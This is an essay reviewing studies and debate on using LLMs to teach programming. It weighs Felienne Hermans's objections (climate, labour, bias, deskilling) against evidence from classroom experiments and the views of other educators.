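The Codex experiment supports her. Kazemitabaar and colleagues first tested the children on Scratch, a language in which programs are built from blocks, and later split them by score. Among the stronger half, those who had used Codex did significantly better a week after the training than those who hadn't. Among the weaker half, Codex helped the children write code during the training but made almost no difference to their later test results. The researchers suggest that the stronger children already understood loops and conditions from Scratch and only needed help expressing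 them in Python. Each of the four groups had only 16 to 18 children.

In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather and colleagues describe a similar divide among the novices they observed. Strong students used AI tools to reach a solution faster, while struggling students often finished thinking they had understood more than they had.

An early version of *AI Meets the Classroom* reported that students without prior knowledge gained more from access to an LLM. In a later version, Lehmann and colleagues pooled the 176 students from their two experiments, split them by their scores on a test before the course, and found the opposite. They estimate that students in the upper group answered about two and a half more of the 20 final questions if they had ChatGPT, while in the lower group it made no difference to the total. Weaker students with ChatGPT understood less, by about one question, than those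 without it who had finished as many exercises, but they also tended to finish more exercises, which made up for the difference. The finding that LLMs harm weaker students therefore applies to their understanding of each topic, not to their overall test scores.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Lehmann and colleagues note that in workplaces, AI raises the output of the least skilled people most. The weaker children who used Codex also produced more, but they did not learn more.

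"Prior knowledge" also means different things in different studies. The stronger students in both beginner experiments were still beginners, and most of those in the laboratory had never used Python. In the Anthropic trial, even people with seven or more years of experience scored lower on average if they had used AI. The library was new to them, so the prior knowledge that helps is probably some knowledge of the particular thing they are trying to learn.

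In the laboratory experiments, scores on the first test did not predict how many solutions a student requested. If that holds more widely, telling weaker students to ask better questions will not be enough to close the gap with stronger students, because weaker students may get less out of the same answer.

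## Whether teachers should adopt the tools, and how other educators responded

Hermans went to a symposium panel in June 2024 to argue that teachers should discuss why and why not to use LLMs before they discuss whether or how. She thought her field had skipped that conversation, and she summed up the field's mood with a Dutch saying that roughly means "not because we have to, but because we can". In two blog posts that week, she answered three common reasons for adopting LLMs and then gave four of her own for refusing.

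### Professionals use them

Hermans called it "a pretty good point" that students who want to become programmers should learn to use LLMs if professionals do. But she replied that nobody yet understood how professionals used LLMs, or knew whether they would still use them that way when current students graduated. She also doubted that preparing students for work was the real motive. Degree courses teach little about GitHub, debuggers and code review, which programmers use, but they do teach LaTeX, a typesetting system popular with academics but little used in industry. Hermans suspected that her colleagues simply found LLMs cool, as they did LaTeX.

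A department could fix that inconsistency by teaching debuggers and code review alongside LLMs, so the LaTeX comparison is a weak argument. Her point about uncertainty is stronger, but later developments have weakened half of it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Those tasks have checkable answers, unlike much of a programmer's job, but professional use of LLMs is clearly not a fad.

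Northeastern University's *Thoughts about the Role of AI in Education (January 2026)* (2026) argues bluntly for adoption. It tells programmers who found AI "kind of okay" that they have not really tried it, and says universities should change their curricula. Birkenkrahe (2026), who teaches programming, heard from former students that AI had changed their jobs but had not replaced them. One of them said he can't remember what he did before he had it. However, these were good students who had learned to program without AI, and Birkenkrahe thinks employers hired them for their ability to solve problems with programming.

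The other half of Hermans's point has held up well, because professional practice has changed in the time it takes to finish a degree. Leo Porter of the University of California San Diego and Daniel Zingaro of the University of Toronto wrote a textbook for beginners who program with Copilot. In the 2023 SE Radio interview *Leo Porter and Daniel Zingaro on Learning to Program with LLMs*, they said that LLMs work best on one function at a time and struggle with larger tasks. A student who learned this in 2023 would have found it out of date by graduation.

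In *From Imitation Games to Robot-Teachers*, a review of research on LLMs in computing education, Kohn (2025) replies that, whatever the models can do, professionals use them to be productive, while novices need to learn. Working the way experts do is often a poor way to learn. Kohn thinks older arguments also wrongly treated novices like experts when they held that beginners should start with professional languages and editors because these are the "real deal". Hermans built Hedy on the opposite principle, that beginners should not start with professional tools.

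Kohn also cites interviews with five professional developers, who saw no need to train people specifically in LLMs but wanted them to know the fundamentals. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) reports a similar recommendation, that some developers need more coursework in syntax, algorithms and debugging to use AI productively. Professional use of LLMs is therefore a good reason for students to work with them before they graduate, but a weak reason to start in the first term.

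Hermans has since begun to question the premise, asking in the abstract of her 2026 talk to professional developers at DDD Europe, "Can we use AI for programming?"

### LLMs can do some of the teaching

Hermans likes marking and making slides, and wonders why anyone who wants to automate teaching became a teacher. She says that marking shows her how well her teaching has worked, and that preparing slides helps her organise her thoughts. A teacher who leaves both tasks to software loses these benefits.

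She also points out that people have long been able to teach themselves most of a computer science degree from library books and, later, YouTube, yet enrolment keeps rising. She concludes that universities also offer context, fellow students, contact with teachers, and the discovery of things you did not know you did not know. She does not mention that they also offer a diploma. As a small example of what contact with a teacher can do, she says in the profile by VU Amsterdam that students in a tutorial sometimes ask a question only because nobody else has and they feel bad for the teacher, but they still learn something from it.

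The best answer to Hermans is that there are too few teachers. In *Generative AI in Computing Education*, a 2024 article from University College Dublin, Becker and Mac Namee expect virtual assistants that are always available and can answer the same question repeatedly. AI can also write teaching material. Early attempts needed a lot of checking, though models have improved greatly since then. In *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (2023), Denny, Prather and colleagues had Codex generate 240 programming exercises. Of the 165 that came with both a sample solution and tests, only 51 had a solution that passed the tests.

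Kohn notes that supporters make two conflicting promises about LLMs. They say the tools will free teachers for more meaningful work and also let universities teach many more students. If a university uses the saved hours to teach larger classes, the teacher becomes what Kohn calls "a mere course administrator".

Hermans's own advice complicates her reply, because she recommends multiple-choice questions and some automatic checks, which also save teachers from reading students' work. She could say that a tally of wrong answers still shows what a class has misunderstood. But an LLM could produce a similar summary from students' programs, so what a teacher loses depends on what the software reports.

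Hermans also asks which students a tool would help. In a class of 50 with ten confused students and ten bored ones, any choice the teacher makes will suit some students better than others. She suspects that many computer scientists design courses for people like themselves, who are likely to be excited about LLMs.

### Students will use them anyway

Teachers have always made rules they could not fully enforce, such as "don't collaborate on homework". In *Why so fatalistic about AI?*, Hermans asks why so many of them give up at once when it comes to LLMs. She partly blames AI companies for spreading the idea that everyone will soon use their products all the time. The companies also spend money on universities. In March 2025 Hermans worked out that the 50 million OpenAI planned to invest in 15 American universities came to about 0.02% of the company's value.

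She argues that a rule also sets a norm, so students who break it know they are doing something wrong and think differently about their work. As an example, she says that only a minority in the Netherlands supported same-sex marriage when it became legal, and that the law then helped to make it more popular. She gives no figures, and support may already have been growing when the law passed. She also cites no study of whether students who use ChatGPT against the rules learn more than students who have permission.

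Her other reply comes from an older colleague, who told her that when students cheat, the teacher is being unreasonable. She thought this was silly at the time, but now thinks that if many students cheat, the assignment may be unclear or too hard, or the students may have too many other deadlines. The interviews Kohn reviews offer some support, since students said they used LLMs to avoid "busy work" and "meaningless" assignments. Kohn also cites a study that found little change in cheating after LLMs arrived.

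But the colleague was speaking before students had a free tool that does the assignment in seconds. Cheating used to take some effort, and now a tired student can easily cheat even on a reasonable exercise. When Lehmann and colleagues allowed copying in the lab, students often asked for solutions before trying the questions.

A ban can also be unfair to the students who obey it, because those who don't may get better marks. Kohn reports that software for detecting LLM use is unreliable and biased against people who write in English as a second language. One solution is to stop grading homework, which Hermans saw schools doing by late 2026. Teachers who do this can still ask students not to use an LLM, and tell them why.

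Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and six instructors for *Relying on LLMs*, and found the instructors moving from banning the tools towards assessing students' prompts and chat logs. The instructors still objected to students having an LLM solve programming quizzes, but both groups broadly accepted using one to correct them. These instructors set norms, as Hermans wants, but for particular uses, and a sample of six is too small to show how common their approach is.

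### Four reasons to refuse

The panel invitation mentioned "opportunities, challenges, and potential solutions". Hermans replied on 5 June 2024, in *Why not to use LLMs in computer science education?*, with four objections that she considers fundamental and impossible to fix.

**Climate.** Hermans wrote, citing the BBC, that generative AI would soon emit as much CO2 as the whole of the Netherlands. She was probably thinking of an October 2023 BBC report that compared AI's possible energy use by 2027 with that of the Netherlands, but the underlying forecast was about electricity. A country also emits CO2 from cars, boilers and factories, so matching its electricity use would normally produce much lower emissions than the country's total. The forecast also predates three years of data-centre building, so it can't show what AI emits in 2026. Nor can a teacher work out from an industry-wide total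 how much one programming course would add.

Hermans objects to LLMs because they rely on underpaid and overworked content moderators, just as she stopped buying fast fashion because of how that industry treats its workers. She also feels exploited herself. She published the code of Hedy, perhaps a hundred thousand lines, so that people could learn from it, under a licence that lets them build on it. She would be happy for someone to make a JavaScript version, but objects to companies taking the code out of its context and selling it. She doesn't know whether this is illegal, but says it breaks the "informal contract" she had in mind. Denny and colleagues mention a class action against Copilot over a similar complaint. In a footnote, Hermans recalls professors who once hated Microsoft for making money from software, and is baffled that her field is now excited about Copilot.

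Hermans fears that bias in LLMs will undo the limited progress computer science has made in attracting a more diverse group of students. She writes that when people asked GPT who made Hedy, the programming language she created, it named a man. She also cites research in which LLMs associated genius with men and rated African American English as lazier.

The university where Hermans studied grew from 5,000 students to 12,000 in about 20 years. A lecturer with 80 essays to grade in a day may feel she has to use AI. If she does, she stops learning from her students' mistakes, and the university doesn't notice that she has too much work. Hermans says such a workload might have led to a strike before ChatGPT. She also expected right-wing governments to cut budgets if academics said AI could replace them.

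If LLMs helped beginners learn, the objections about climate and labour would still stand, because they concern how companies build and run the models. But they would have to be weighed against a real benefit, whereas Hermans weighs them against cat videos and not having to read documentation. They also seem less permanent than she claims, since companies could use cleaner electricity, pay moderators properly and license the code they train on. Bias would also remain a problem even if LLMs helped beginners, because a tool can teach Python well and still present only men as inventors of programming languages.

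Her objection about teachers' skills depends most on how well the tools teach. If a tool taught well without much help, their teachers' loss of some skill would matter less to students. It would still matter to the teachers, and someone would have to notice when the tool taught badly.

### Braverman and deskilling

The last objection draws on a theory from Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who published *Labor and Monopoly Capital* in 1974. As *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises it, managers split complex work into small repetitive operations and keep the planning for themselves. Workers then need less training and cost less, and the resulting loss of skill is called deskilling. In the VU Amsterdam profile, Hermans gives the example of shoemakers, who once made entire shoes, whereas a worker on an assembly line makes a small part of one. She asks whether people who leave their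 essays and presentations to algorithms are deskilling themselves.

She had told Verhoeven something similar in 2023, without mentioning Braverman. She said that supermarket employees who used to scan the shopping and perhaps have a chat had become security guards for the self-checkouts.

The theory fits teachers well, because a lecturer who presents AI-made slides and signs off AI-given grades has handed over the planning. Programmers are a harder case, because they can keep the planning and leave the typing to AI. Newport thinks they should still worry. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, he responds to a demonstration in which a programmer directed AI agents like a "fleet commander", and warns that employers can more easily control people who outsource their skilled work.

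Novices risk never acquiring a skill, rather than losing one they already have. Automation can cause this by taking over the tasks that once gave people practice, and *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) applies Braverman's ideas to the problem. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* proposes, as one safeguard, not automating the tasks that teach developers the most.

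Some critics accuse Braverman of romanticising craftwork. Others think his readers overemphasise deskilling. Mikamoto, in *Real Subsumption and AI*, cites the view that Braverman was really describing a polarisation of working conditions. Hermans comes close to that reading when she talks about power. In her 2026 interview with de Jong, she blamed employers for encouraging AI and for the pressure to produce, which she called part of a wider capitalist system that people should oppose. One of her talks on AI in education was advertised on Meetup with Karl Marx as an "unlikely side-kick".

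### Educators who welcomed the tools

Porter and Zingaro agree with Hermans about what is wrong with introductory courses. They told SE Radio that students spend so much time on missing colons and brackets that teachers barely get to testing or to breaking a problem into parts. Hermans wants separate exercises for each skill, while Porter and Zingaro let Copilot write the syntax. Students divide the problem into functions, ask Copilot for one at a time, read the result line by line, and test it.

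Students have to write the test cases themselves, because otherwise the program and its tests could both be wrong. Porter hopes they will test Copilot's code more carefully than their own, which they tend to trust because they wrote it. Distrust may not be enough, though, since many of the Hamburg students kept going back to a chatbot after its code had visibly failed.

Porter and Zingaro made students divide up the problem partly because LLMs could not handle large tasks, and that reason has weakened considerably. They also wanted students to understand the structure of a program so that they could change it later, which is still a good reason. By February 2024 Porter had taught the course for the first time. Becker and Mac Namee reported that it went "very well" overall, but they gave no test scores. They also quoted Porter's hope that LLMs would bring a more diverse group of people into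 programming, whereas Hermans fears the opposite.

Becker and Mac Namee describe generative AI as a catalyst for changes that education needed anyway, since grades were already an imperfect measure of learning. Hermans had hoped for much the same when ChatGPT came out. By June 2024, she thought most teachers had kept their old exercises and simply accepted the LLMs.

Denny and colleagues end their article with "we must adopt or perish", but the rest of it is more cautious. They warn that novices may stop reading the problem or thinking through the steps, and they argue that writing code is still a valuable way for them to learn. Their urgency came from a test in which Codex scored about 78% on two first-year exams and ranked 17th among 71 students. By the summer of 2023, according to Becker and Mac Namee, GPT-4 got full marks on every question but one.

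James Prather, who co-wrote the "adopt or perish" article, later led *The Widening Gap*, which reported less encouraging findings about struggling students.

These three texts appeared before Hermans's posts of June 2024, so none is a reply to her. A later paper on AI in education from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) contradicts her starting point: "Whether to use AI in education is not the question".

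### Educators closer to Hermans, and a use of her book

Kohn quotes "adopt or perish" as an example of moral panic, a sociological term for public alarm in which dramatic language shuts down debate. He prefers the caution of medicine, where people don't rush to adopt technology that might harm patients. But a claim can sound alarmist and still be true, and some dramatic predictions about programming jobs look more accurate in 2026 than they did in 2025. Kohn's stronger argument is that if education exists to help people grow, rather than to supply the labour market, a new tool changes less than its supporters think. Hermans says similar things, but Kohn had submitted a first version in March 2024, before her posts. He had also worked with Denny, Prather and Becker on a large 2023 report about LLMs, so these disagreements are between close colleagues.

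*What can computer science educators learn from the failures of top-down pedagogy?* (Thorgeirsson, Ewen and Su, 2025) compares courses that rely heavily on LLMs with whole-language reading instruction. There, children read entire sentences from the start and guess unfamiliar words from context, without first practising how letters sound. The method was popular with teachers, but the evidence went against it. The researchers fear that students who begin with prompts will likewise get results without understanding how they come about, though they accept that such courses may be more motivating. The comparison is a warning rather than a finding about programming, and the Codex experiment with children offers it little support.

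Overklift and Zaidman (2026), in *Pragmatic Use of Generative AI in an Introductory Programming Course*, describe three interventions during a ten-week course, meant to convince their students that they still needed to understand programming. Subtle mistakes in the AI's solutions surprised the students, and the teachers became more certain that they should keep teaching programming in depth.

INNOQ's 2026 series examines what happens to programmers' skills when they delegate mental work. It draws on cognitive psychology, including Hermans's *The Programmer's Brain*, but not on her posts about AI. INNOQ explains Anthropic's results mainly by saying that programmers who delegate everything skip elaboration, which means connecting new information to what you already know. It adds that making and fixing your own errors teaches you how systems fail, which you need to know to check code written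 by AI.

INNOQ's stated goal "isn't to reject AI, but to use it deliberately", whereas by 2026 Hermans wanted no generative AI in education at all. Her book doesn't show which position is right. It explains why skipping mental work is harmful, but whether people will still do that work with an AI tool at hand depends on their habits.
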